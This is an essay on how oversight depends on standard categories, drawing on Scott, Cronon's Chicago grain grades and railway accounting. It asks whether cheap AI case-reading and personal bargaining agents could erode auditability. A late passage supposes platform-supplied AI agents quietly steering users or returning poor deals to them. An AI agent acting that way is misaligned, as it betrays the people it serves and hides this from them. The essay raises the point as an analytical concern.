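# Oversight and accountability when AI lets organisations work without standard categories

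## What is bureaucratic legibility, and why does oversight depend on it?

Large organisations seldom deal with people one at a time. An employer sorts its staff into job titles and pay grades, a welfare office sorts claimants into benefit classes, and an insurer sorts drivers into risk classes. Each of these classes is a standard category, meaning that it is fixed in advance and everybody in it is treated under the same rule. Organisations came to rely on standard categories largely because reading every case in full was too expensive. Cheap artificial intelligence may remove that reason. Language models, the AI systems that read and write ordinary text, can go through a long personal file in seconds, so an organisation could switch to individual handling, which means deciding each case from its full description without sorting it first.

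Overseers also use an organisation's categories. An overseer is anyone outside a decision who checks it, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court, a legislature, a journalist or the person the decision affects. Like the organisation, overseers cannot read every case. Firms did not invent job titles to help labour inspectors, but when a firm drops its titles for its own reasons, inspectors lose them too. How much this matters depends on what overseers do with categories, and most of the evidence on that comes from forests, tax rolls, wheat and railways.

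### How states made people and things legible

Legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is how far people and things have become simple and standard enough for a distant authority to see and manage them. Scott set out to explain why governments so often quarrel with nomads, hill peoples and others who move around, and came to think that the reason was what officials could see. An early modern king knew very little about his subjects' land, harvests or wealth, or even who they were.

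Scott's model case is a forest. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony developed a science of forestry, mainly to forecast timber revenue. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, had assistants walk side by side through a carefully chosen sample plot and mark every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. Subtracting the leftover nails of each colour from the starting number gave the number of trees in each size class. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class contained. An official could multiply that amount by the number of trees in the class, add up the results for all five classes, and scale the total from the plot to the whole forest to work out what the forest was worth without visiting it.

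The foresters then changed the forest to suit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted trees of one age in straight rows, very often Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well, but peasants could no longer use the forest for grazing, food and medicines, and the tables did not record that loss. The second planting did worse. Scott cites a production loss of 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, apparently because the new forest lacked the litter, insects and birds that had maintained the soil.

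Scott points out that taxpayers, unlike trees, can answer back, so his account of surnames is the better guide to what happens when officials categorise people. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Villagers hardly needed surnames, but tax collectors needed them to tell people apart, because most men shared a handful of Christian names. When Florence attempted a census of its subjects and their property in 1427, second names were less common farther from the tax office. A third of households in the city declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

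In November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, decreed that Filipinos must take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials sent each town a few alphabetical pages, so whole towns had surnames starting with the same letter. Priests and officials could no longer accept any document that used another name. Clavería expected to spend perhaps 20,000 pesos on the registers and to collect 100,000 or 200,000 more in revenue every year. But the registers rarely recorded people's previous names, so officials found it exceptionally hard to trace property and tax payments from before the change. Anyone who changes how people are described, without recording how the old descriptions match the new ones, can no longer check the earlier period against the later one.

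Scott calls categories indispensable, even though his book is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. Without them a government cannot vaccinate everybody or tax people according to what they can pay. The great disasters in the book, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Legibility makes an authority better able to pursue its purposes, whatever they are. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, under Nazi occupation, used the excellent Dutch population registry to produce a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The map guided the round-ups. Scott remarks that the same information could in principle have been used to feed the people on the map.

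The drawback he stresses is how much a category leaves out. An official who counts somebody as "gainfully employed" discards everything else about that person's working life, which may change from day to day, and then treats everyone in the class as interchangeable. Local and practical knowledge, which rarely fits a form, tends to lose its standing. People at the centre who can read the new format gain an advantage over those who can't.

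People are not necessarily freer when the state cannot see them. The economist Brad DeLong made this objection in a reply to Scott in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2010). His example is Anoup, a peasant in the time of the Emperor Justinian, who does not seem to have benefited from living in a countryside that was thoroughly illegible to the emperor. Landlords there kept private strongmen who beat tenants. One of those landlords, Flavius Apion, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, which made matters worse for the tenants.

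Scott's own chapter on measures contains some of the best evidence for DeLong's side. French lords before the Revolution found it hard to raise feudal dues openly, so they changed the size of the measures instead, lending grain in small baskets and taking repayment in large ones. Scott reports an estimate that the bushel for collecting the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. When commoners drew up their grievances just before the Revolution, they consistently asked for equal measures, while the nobility and clergy did not raise the matter. A fixed, public bushel would let a peasant show that the lord was taking more than custom allowed, which the peasant could only suspect while the lord controlled the local bushel.

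A standard category can let the authority see the population and let outsiders see what the authority is doing. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo calls the second function scrutability.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) modelled bureaucracy as a hierarchy of officials who work under written rules, with a clear division of labour and an impersonal order (*Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). Weber's own text, as excerpted in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, starts from fixed areas of jurisdiction that laws or administrative regulations define. Rules also limit the means of coercion an official may use. Weber thought the same elements governed advanced private firms, where he called them bureaucratic management (Oregon State University, *Bureaucracy*). No real office matches this model, but it explains why rule-bound offices are comparatively easy to check. If a written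 rule specifies which official may decide which class of case, and on what grounds, an outsider with the rule and the file can see whether the official followed it.

### Grain grades in Chicago

Merchants built the same device for themselves. In *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon describes how they did this for wheat. Until the 1850s, grain travelled in sacks, and each farmer's grain remained separate until a final customer bought it. Steam-powered elevators were tall warehouses in which conveyor belts lifted loose grain into bins. They could move a bushel from railway car to ship for half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where labourers still carried sacks. To fill their bins, elevator operators wanted to mix many farmers' wheat, but property law was an obstacle because each farmer owned particular grain.

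In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, divided wheat into three categories (white winter, red winter and spring) and set a quality standard for each. From then on, a farmer's wheat went into a bin with other wheat of the same grade, and the farmer received a receipt for an equal quantity of that grade.

Wheat did not get careful individual attention before the grades arrived. Cronon quotes an 1852 letter about four farmers who came to Chicago, one with sprouted wheat, one with dirty wheat, one with good wheat deliberately mixed with dirt and chaff, and one with clean wheat of prime quality. All four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel, because the elevators had no reliable way to tell the lots apart and store them separately. Farmers therefore stopped cleaning their grain. The Board's first categories were too crude to fix this. From 1857 it divided spring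 wheat into three grades, and in 1858 it added one called "Rejected". By 1860 it had ten grades for wheat alone and its own inspectors, whom the elevator operators had reluctantly agreed to let into their warehouses.

Once people trusted the grades, a dealer in New York could read the Chicago price off the telegraph and order five thousand bushels of No. 2 spring wheat without seeing a sample. Traders could also sell wheat before it was harvested, and a large futures market grew out of this.

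The grades also opened a way to make money out of the difference between the wheat and its label. In 1860 No. 1 spring wheat had to weigh more than 59 pounds a bushel and No. 2 had to weigh from 56 to 59; anything lighter was Rejected. Cronon works through an example. One farmer sells 1,000 bushels weighing 59 pounds, which is No. 2. Another sells 1,000 bushels weighing 55 pounds, which is Rejected and fetches ten cents less. The elevator operator mixes them and has 2,000 bushels averaging 57 pounds, all of it No. 2. The gain is 1,000 bushels times ten cents, or $100, for no work beyond opening two chutes. Nor did the operator have to stop there. On the same figures, each bushel of the heavy wheat could carry three of the light and still come out at exactly 56 pounds:

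(59 + 3 × 55) / 4 = 56

That would have brought in $300.

Farmers thought the money was theirs but had trouble explaining why, because the elevator had paid each of them the correct price for the grade and had to mix wheat within a grade to function. Their loss was the difference between what a particular load was worth and what its grade was worth, and the system depended on people agreeing to ignore that difference. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) take the episode as a warning about what they call coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and discard the rest. They argue that farmers struggled to mobilise against a system that looked technical and favoured others in ways that were hard to put into words, and they expect citizens to have the same difficulty with AI.

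That reading is right about the words but a little too pessimistic about the mobilising. In Cronon's account, the farmers and their allies got much of what they wanted within a few years, and the grades themselves helped them.

### What overseers do with categories

Political speech uses the word "accountability" loosely, but Mark Bovens gave it a narrow definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that has become a standard reference in the study of public administration. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor (an official, an agency, a firm) must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

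Under this definition, an organisation that publishes a lot of data but answers to nobody in particular is transparent but not accountable. Consultation before a decision doesn't qualify either, because account-giving concerns past conduct. Bovens also required that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is only supplying information. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose bad treatment and leave parliament to put pressure on a minister.

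The history of the word "accountability" fits the two directions of legibility rather well. Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, for the Domesday Books. Rulers then held their subjects to account, whereas in modern usage officials answer to citizens.

Each stage of Bovens's account needs categories in practice, though he was not writing about them. An actor has to report its conduct in a form the forum can understand, and the forum needs something to judge that conduct against. Overseers have used standard categories for five purposes: comparing cases, counting and sampling them, tracing who decided, giving people notice of the rule, and helping people contest decisions and organise. Chicago's wheat provides examples of nearly all five.

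The most basic way standard categories support oversight is by making comparison possible. In the 1860s, stories circulated in Illinois of farmers who sent two carloads of identical grain to Chicago and had one graded No. 1 and the other Rejected, a difference of ten to fifteen cents a bushel. The second carload is a comparator, a case similar enough that different treatment calls for an explanation. If an elevator had quoted a separate price for every load, the farmer would have had two prices but no way to tell whether the inspection or the wheat was at fault.

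The Board of Trade replied that such things happened, but rarely. Anecdotes cannot settle a dispute about frequency, so overseers have to count. Critics had accused Chicago's grain elevator operators of issuing receipts for wheat that did not exist. The 1870 Illinois constitution required the operators to post weekly notices of how much grain of each grade they held and to keep a public register of all outstanding receipts. Anyone could then compare the receipts with the stock for each grade. Sampling also depends on classes, because a few cases can stand for many only if they are alike in some agreed sense. Beckmann's nails worked on that principle. Scott's medical example is the American Centers for Disease Control, whose network of sample hospitals revealed several diseases, including AIDS, as patterns across many patients.

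Oversight also depends on knowing who made a decision. Jennifer Raso and Victoria Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy* (2024), describe the allocation of decision-making power as a legal function of bureaucracy. Bureaucracy distributes authority among tiers of officials, so the public can tell who is responsible for a decision. In January 1871 the Board of Trade discovered that someone had graded a shipment of No. 3 oats mixed with Rejected barley as No. 2. A named official was responsible for grading, so the Board could suspend its chief inspector, R. McChesney, who had apparently acted at the request of one of the Board's own directors.

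Publishing a category also lets people predict how they will be classified. A farmer who knew that No. 2 spring wheat had to weigh at least 56 pounds a bushel could check the weight at home, clean the wheat if it fell short, and know roughly what to expect in Chicago. The inspector had to apply the same threshold. Some other criteria made grades much harder to predict. No. 1 white winter had to be "plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", and two honest people could disagree about plumpness.

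Contesting and organising are harder to link to any one feature of a category, but the Illinois campaign shows how they work. A shared label turned thousands of private disappointments into a common complaint about grading. An 1867 act failed because it relied on civil suits against the elevator operators, and nobody in the trade dared to bring one. The 1870 constitution succeeded. It required the weekly notices and also forbade operators to mix different grades without permission. In 1871 the legislature handed inspection to a state commission, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld this kind of regulation in *Munn v. Illinois*. By 1874 the main eastern ports were accepting Chicago grades without dispute.

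When the farmers met at Bloomington in April 1870, they passed resolutions against monopolies and high rates but did not address grading. A committee of the Board of Trade drafted the article on warehouses, because traders understood the tricks from the inside and had their own reasons for wanting them stopped. This part of the story best supports Farrell and Shalizi, because categories made the complaint possible but insiders were still needed to say exactly what was wrong.

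A more recent dispute also shows that a category can start an argument about discrimination even when it is inaccurate. In *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, Will Rinehart (2024) describes how Facebook sorted its users into named groups for advertisers, including one called "African-American multicultural affinity". Only 13 percent of users in a 2019 Pew Research Center survey said that their categories described them very accurately, and Facebook placed Rinehart, who is white, in the African-American group. The National Fair Housing Alliance could still point to the targeting tools, and it alleged that they let landlords exclude people from housing advertisements by sex, religion, family status or national origin. Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled in 2022 and removed thousands of categories.

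### A regulator that wrote its own categories

In all these cases the overseers adopted categories that somebody else had made, but sometimes no usable ones exist. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to see that railway charges were "reasonable and just". The Commission could hardly judge a charge without knowing what it cost to run the railway, and each company kept its books in its own way.

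Different accounting methods made railways hard to compare. Suppose a railway takes in $10 million a year, spends $7 million on running trains and another $1 million on replacing old bridges with stronger ones. Its profit is $2 million if its accountants treat the bridges as an operating expense, and $3 million if they treat them as an investment. The higher profit makes the railway's rates look much less reasonable. Both figures are honest, but a regulator comparing two railways that had made different choices could mistake a difference in accounting for a difference in profitability.

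The economist Henry Carter Adams was the Commission's statistician for more than twenty years and spent much of that time on a uniform classification of railway revenues and expenses, partly in consultation with the companies' accounting officers. Persuasion had limited success, and in 1906 the Hepburn Act let the Commission prescribe the form of the accounts, send examiners to inspect them, and treat keeping any other accounts as an offence. The new rules took effect in 1907. When carriers objected, the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's power over their books in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Goodrich Transit Co.* (1912).

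The most instructive part is the ban on other accounts, which kept managers from running the business on one set of books and showing the Commission another. By forcing both parties to work from the same categories, Congress made it hard for managers to deceive the Commission without also confusing themselves. The episode also shows that a legislature can create categories for oversight by law, without waiting for them to emerge as a by-product of administration, although in this case it took two decades and a court fight.

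### Why outsiders trust standard numbers, and what auditing does to the thing audited

Standard numbers leave out a lot, yet people believe them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that outsiders trust a number calculated by a fixed rule because they don't have to trust the person who produced it as much. If two clerks who have never met would arrive at the same figure, the figure doesn't depend on either clerk's honesty or good sense. Porter called quantification a technology of distance because it serves people who cannot know one another.

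Porter concluded from this that experts with secure authority often prefer to use their judgement, and turn to strict rules when they are weak and under attack. This contradicts the usual picture of experts imposing numbers on everyone else. His leading example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, private power companies and rival federal agencies all had reasons to dispute the Corps's figures, and under that pressure the Corps made its cost-benefit analysis a uniform procedure. French state engineers, who were no less mathematical but far more secure, left more to discretion.

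Standardised measures often sacrifice accuracy. Scott quotes Porter on the "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate" ones, since a more accurate method is of little use to outsiders if nobody elsewhere can repeat it. These measures then shape how people behave. The economist Diane Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, describes how governments steer towards gross domestic product, the standard total of a country's output, and how people respond to the resulting policies, although the measure's designers left out household work and nature. Coyle also cites Porter's observation that methods of this kind succeed most fully where people can reshape society to fit them.

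Michael Power, a professor of accounting, looked at the same problem from the auditor's side in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing spread from company finance to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could not observe all the teaching and nursing, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for checking itself, such as written objectives, documented procedures and performance measures. Organisations without these had to create them to become auditable. Power described two ways this could go wrong. Staff might produce the paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, which he called decoupling. Or the audit might change the work itself, so that staff did what auditors could register and neglected the rest, which he called colonisation. He doubted that anyone could say how much assurance all this auditing produced.

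Power's argument is a reason not to idealise the oversight that categories have made possible. That oversight always checked conduct only as the categories described it, so people who understood the categories could stay within them and still take advantage. Before Illinois restricted mixing, an elevator operator who blended wheat down to 56 pounds would have passed an honest inspection, because the wheat really was No. 2.

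## How could cheap AI make standard categories unnecessary?

Standard categories fit many people badly, but organisations keep them as long as the bad fit costs less than reading every case properly. Cheap AI changes this comparison by lowering the cost of reading cases. Legal economists worked out how to compare the two costs in the 1990s, when they wanted to know why some laws are precise and others vague.

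### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

In law, a rule is a command whose content lawmakers decide before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Despite its name, a standard category works like a rule, while individual handling works like a legal standard.

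Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between them largely as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to find out in advance what it should require. A standard usually costs more to use. A driver who wants to comply has to guess what a judge would think reasonable, and the judge later has to work it out from the facts. Lawmakers pay for creation once, whereas the cost of use comes round with every case, so rules win when there are many cases. If a rule costs R to create and r for each use, and a standard costs S to create and s for each use, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases n is large enough:

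n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £5 a case to apply, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £200 a case to apply. The rule is cheaper overall beyond about 4,600 cases. Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because it costs them less to find out what a rule requires.

Rules can be detailed, though critics usually complain that they are crude. Kaplow distinguished how much detail a law contains from when someone decides its content. A single speed limit of 30 is too slow for an empty, dry road and too fast for fog, but a legislature could write different limits for fog, rain, darkness and heavy traffic, and the result would still be a rule. Legislatures mostly don't, because drafters would have to work out all those limits and drivers would have to learn them.

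*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) argues that machines will remove this obstacle. Lawmakers would set a goal, and predictive software would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands, one for every possible situation. The driver would need to read only the speed that applied on that road in that weather. Casey and Niblett call such a command a micro-directive. They expect it to combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either, so lawmakers would no longer have to choose between them. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes the takedown notice under American copyright law, a demand that one recipient remove particular material, as an early example already in use.

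John McGinnis, in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* (Law & Liberty), expects computers to push the law the other way, towards standards. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't be sure how a court will apply it. That uncertainty shrinks as software gets better at searching past cases and predicting the next one. Standards would keep their advantage of evolving as courts meet new facts, so on this view the law wouldn't need the giant catalogue.

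The disagreement matters for oversight, since a judge who applies a standard normally publishes reasons that other people can read and attack, and an entry in a catalogue of millions may come with none. On the point that concerns standard categories, however, the two predictions agree. Broad classes owe much of their appeal to the cost of detail, and computers are making detail cheap. (Whether a government could lawfully address a separate command to each citizen is another matter.)

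Kaplow counts the costs to the lawmaker, the person deciding how to act and the adjudicator, but not to an auditor who wants to check ten thousand of the adjudicator's decisions. Including the auditor's costs can reverse the result.

### A worked example

Take an agency that decides 100,000 applications for disability support a year. All the figures here are invented to show how the argument works.

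If the agency sorts applicants into benefit classes, it spends £10 a case on designing the classes and enforcing their boundaries, and £5 a case on applying them. Because the classes fit badly, some people get more than they need and others get too little, which costs another £30 a case on average and brings the total to £45. Having an experienced official read every file would cost £200 a case, so the agency keeps using classes. Then a language model becomes available that can read a file for £2. Its mistakes cost £10 a case on average, for a total of £12.

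| Illustrative cost per case | Benefit classes | Human reading | AI reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and policing classes | £10 | none | none |
| Applying classes or reading files | £5 | £200 | £2 |
| Misfit or misjudgement | £30 | not counted | £10 |
| **Total without overseers** | **£45** | **£200** | **£12** |
| Added verification cost | none | not counted | £40 |
| **Total with overseers** | **£45** | **£200 or more** | **£52** |

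The last two rows add verification cost, which is what overseers spend on checking the agency's decisions. When the agency uses benefit classes, an auditor can sample each class and check whether its members were treated the same. If the agency drops the classes, the auditor has to read whole files and reconstruct why each applicant got what they got. If that adds £40 a case, the switch saves the agency £3.3 million but costs overseers £4 million, a net loss of £700,000. The agency switches anyway because it doesn't pay the overseers' costs.

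The decision to switch hardly depends on the made-up numbers. Much of the £30 of misfit falls on applicants, and a callous agency might ignore it, along with the £10 of misjudgement. It would then compare £15 with £2 and still choose the model. The combined loss to everyone depends much more on the numbers. It disappears if the added verification cost is below £33 a case, and AI tools used by overseers might well bring the cost that low.

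Categories used to be cheaper for organisations with many cases, but in this example AI removes that advantage. Suppose the £10 per case for design and policing is really a single bill of £1 million spread over all the agency's cases. Human reading is then cheaper than categories up to about 6,000 cases, which fits the ordinary experience that small organisations can afford to treat people as individuals and large ones can't. AI reading is cheaper than categories at every size, because even an agency with a billion cases, which pays almost nothing per case for design and policing, still loses £35 a case on application and misfit.

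The £4 million is also unlikely to appear in anybody's accounts, because few audit offices would get a bigger budget when an agency changed its software. Most would instead check fewer cases, and more mistakes and favouritism would go undetected.

### Letting people explain themselves in their own words

The most modest proposal for handling people individually keeps the administrative office and changes what people have to submit. Plurality's *Adaptive Administration*, a chapter in a book about technology and cooperation across social differences, begins with how little a CV, a tax return or a medical intake sheet records of a person's life. Administrators discard information partly on purpose, to be impartial.

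Standard categories also make organisations rigid. In the late 1990s a Dutch airline shredded hundreds of live squirrels because they lacked the right paperwork to pass through Schiphol airport. An office can avoid such results by adding categories and exceptions, but then its rules become so complicated that applicants get lost in them and officials gain discretion that outsiders can't follow. People complain that bureaucracy is both heartless and too complicated, and fixing either problem tends to make the other worse.

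Earlier AI automated forms but didn't remove the need for them. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their procedures as nested questions, such as whether a patient has a fever and, if so, whether her eyes are red. Language models learn from examples and accept ordinary speech, so an applicant could describe the situation in their own words. Plurality presents this as a way to adapt to each case as a thoughtful expert might, with a degree of reproducibility and without making people fill in specialised forms.

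The chapter opens with a demonstration that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave at Davos. A farmer in rural India speaks a local language into a basic phone. An AI model translates the farmer's words into the national language of the official forms, helps work out what to enter, and replies aloud. This is useful, but the ministry still receives the same form with the same boxes, and an auditor can still count the entries.

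The chapter treats such continuity as a limitation, because early experiments that fit into rigid structures may reinforce them. Continuity is an advantage for oversight, but it does not reduce misfit. In the worked example, a translator of this sort might reduce the £5 cost of applying the classes, but the £30 that the classes waste would remain. An agency that already had the farmer's full account on file would be tempted to base its decision on that account instead of the classes.

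The chapter also describes a more ambitious possibility, in which AI translates between legal customs as it now translates between languages. Modern states often replaced local practices about land or family obligations because outsiders couldn't understand them. With good enough AI translation, a village might keep its own land customs and still deal with a distant buyer. That would reverse much of what Scott described, where officials simplified villages in order to understand them.

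*Adaptive Administration* warns that models may make bureaucracy even more opaque, that their biases are very hard to map, and that powerful interests could exploit the gaps between legal systems. Hiring software has a particular weakness because it learns from past hires, few of whom had unconventional careers. A standard CV serves people with such careers worst, so the £10 of average misjudgement could hide a much larger error for the applicants the change was meant to help.

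Proposed remedies include immersive shared virtual experiences, which might build trust where mathematical explanation fails, and public deliberation over how to govern the models. Deliberation could settle what goals a model should be given. Neither remedy would help an auditor much in establishing whether an office treated two farmers alike.

### Adapting a general rule to each place

Live governance is a more radical idea. Its supporters start from a trade-off between how well rules suit a particular setting and how widely they can be used. Local customs suit their setting because the people who live by them also make them, but strangers can't easily use them. A national legal code works everywhere because its drafters left out the local detail. Supporters hope AI can mediate between the drafters and each setting by adding that detail back.

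Supporters give the example of a history textbook. At present an author writes one text for each school grade, so the book accounts for a student's needs only by subject and year. With a language model, the author could decide which lessons everybody must get and use the model to tailor the wording, commentary and diagrams to each reader. The author would still impose limits, but only those the subject requires, without the additional ones that print imposes.

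A law on the same pattern would set a purpose and some firm boundaries, and AI would work out with local people what the law required in their town. With micro-directives, by contrast, the machine derives every command from the lawmaker's goal without citizens' involvement.

Nobody has yet specified what such a law would look like, and supporters have deliberately avoided detail. In their main example, the AI assistant of a resident with severe hay fever detects that the trees in a certain park are making people ill, finds other sufferers, models the health effects, compares the costs and benefits of replanting, and drafts a proposal for the council. This is an attractive way for scattered people to organise, but the council would then make an ordinary decision about a park, so the example doesn't show a law that varies from street to street.

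People who receive different versions of a rule may lose any common ground. Supporters answer that common ground was always partly an illusion, since every reader understands a uniform text differently. That is a fair point about textbooks, but it works less well for law, where two neighbours who disagree about a statute can point to the same sentence and ask a court what it means. If each has a version adapted to their own circumstances, they first have to argue about whether the two versions should match. They would still share the boundaries that the drafter fixed, but people could check the versions against those boundaries only to the extent that the boundaries are public and specific.

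### Bargaining case by case

Séb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, would leave many decisions to the people they affect. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money. It usually takes more, because the parties have to find each other, agree terms and enforce them. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. Krier argues that governments fall back on blunt rules because transaction costs are so high, and that personal AI agents could reduce them enormously.

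In Krier's main example, a family has a child with asthma, so its AI agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee", which goes to the family and its neighbours, with the cost of another route. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices and clear the way.

In an invented example, thirty households ask 5 pence each and the family asks £3, so entering the street costs the truck £4.50. The truck goes round if the detour costs £4, but drives through if it costs £6. In that case, the family receives £3 but is exposed to the fumes.

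A ban on trucks relies on a standard category. Krier objects that such a ban treats trivial harms the same as intolerable ones, and essential trips the same as frivolous ones. When Krier lived in London, residents closed a neighbourhood to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With AI agents, a taxi driver could have paid to drive through. Krier mentions Scott's book and thinks agents could finally give central authorities the local knowledge that crude categories miss.

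Krier lists accountability as the first benefit of such a system. At present, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party might quietly bribe an official. Under the new system, the billionaire would have to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access. Krier admits that bribery would still be possible, but expects the open market to create points of comparison and make corruption riskier.

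This is better than a secret bribe, but it isn't quite accountability in Bovens's sense, which concerns past conduct. The bathers have the power to refuse the money, but they use it before anything has happened. After the party, somebody still has to find out whether the billionaire's agent pressed harder on the bathers who looked desperate.

That is harder if people have complete privacy over what their agents learn about them, as Krier thinks they should. Krier suggests that cryptography could let agents pass on preferences without revealing the sensitive facts behind them. There are good reasons to want this, but an overseer could then see from a list of public offers only that one household received 5 pence and the house next door £3. Without knowing about the asthma that explains the difference, the overseer couldn't judge whether it was justified.

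The fees would also keep changing. Krier wants noise limits, kerb use and electricity prices to adjust continuously as bids arrive, rather than stay fixed as they would under a statute. A resident who thought a past fee was unfair would need a record of all the bids at the time it was charged. Krier accepts that markets need predictable rules, and would let property and contract law become stable while parking and noise stayed negotiable.

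### Holdouts, poor people and courts

Krier takes the standard objections to Coase seriously, and the replies to them help show how much of the existing system would have to remain.

When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, one of them may demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner gets the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by answering honestly, since exaggerating can make the deal fail and won't increase anybody's payment.

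That doesn't hold if the price has to satisfy every owner. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £40,000, and the developer would pay up to £180,000 in total. The lowest common price that satisfies all three is £40,000, so the club asks for £120,000. If any one of them falsely claims to need £55,000, the club asks for £165,000, the developer still agrees, and each owner gets £15,000 more.

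Krier has further defences against exaggeration. One is a tax under which owners regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they put on their property, so an owner who claims $10 million is taxed on $10 million. Another makes any coalition that blocks a project reimburse the wider public for what the public loses. Both might work, but Krier also says that the institutions handling holdouts can be voluntary, and a voluntary club cannot tax an owner who declines to join. Some public authority would have to set the rate and measure the public's loss, and it would need rules for doing so. Even inside the club, the owners end up with one price for everybody, which is itself a standard category.

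To address inequality, Krier proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent poor defendants. Vouchers could pay for help with health care, education and democratic decisions, but not with disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. People would settle matters such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of bidding.

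Krier acknowledges, however, that a good agent does not make its owner rich. A poor farmer might still sell pollution rights cheaply to a factory because the farm needs cash now. The result also depends on who holds the right at the start. A truck's operator must pay residents who have a right to clean air, but if trucks have a right to the street, the family with the asthmatic child must pay the operator to keep the truck away. Krier calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice, and would begin with existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them.

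Enforcement also depends on the state. Automatic escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have performed, could settle small deals. But if the trucking company refuses to pay what it owes, Krier says there must be a court with the power to make it pay. Agents also could not bind the government, which can always break its promises. Krier hopes that public records of prices would make such breaches more embarrassing and that automated auditing would make them easier to catch. The scheme therefore relies on courts, auditors and legislatures in several places, even though it was meant to do without crude public rules. These institutions would have to work from whatever records the agents leave.

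### Would the agents work as promised?

Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak and colleagues (2025) share much of Krier's optimism about transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity*, their paper on how AI agents might change markets, explains why agents could do without categories at all. A conventional recommendation system takes fixed inputs, so Netflix's can't suggest a pension, whatever a person's viewing habits reveal. An agent that works in ordinary language can take any statement as an input. Such agents might make it practical to match workers with employers using full rankings of thousands of options, which people don't have the patience to write.

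Flexibility introduces new errors, because people can't fully state what they want and an agent may misread what they do state. Shahidi and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the number of things a person cares about. Somebody selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer cares about schools, light, commuting time and many other things. By the same logic, the truck's agent has an easy job because it only has to minimise the cost of a route, while the family's agent has to put a price on a child's breathing. Companies may therefore get reliable agents well before the people they bargain with do.

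It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring themselves and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers to use while they are on the platform. A lent agent is convenient and well connected, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the platform. The economist David Rothschild, commenting on the chapter in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects consumers to end up with their own agents, provided that dominant platforms don't stop agents from communicating freely across platforms.

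Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, arguing that if switching is easy, users will soon abandon a disloyal agent. But they first have to notice the disloyalty, and someone whose agent always returns slightly poor deals has nothing to compare them with unless they can see other people's deals.

Cheap agents can also make the information they are meant to convey less reliable. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI writes tailored cover letters for free, employers receive more than they can handle and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Krier's peanut example has the same weakness. Airlines refuse to negotiate over allergies because they can't tell a deadly one from a mild one, and Krier expects agents to represent the strength of each passenger's need accurately. But if claiming a severe allergy is free, many agents will claim one. Charging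 passengers to make the claim would deter some false ones, but it would also let a rich passenger with a mild dislike of peanuts outbid a poor passenger with a serious allergy.

Fake identities would make this worse, because one person could run many agents. On the street with the clean air fee, a single resident might pose as ten households. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity systems and verified credentials as remedies. But a credential that certifies a severe allergy puts its holder back in a category, and a doctor or an official has to decide who belongs in it.

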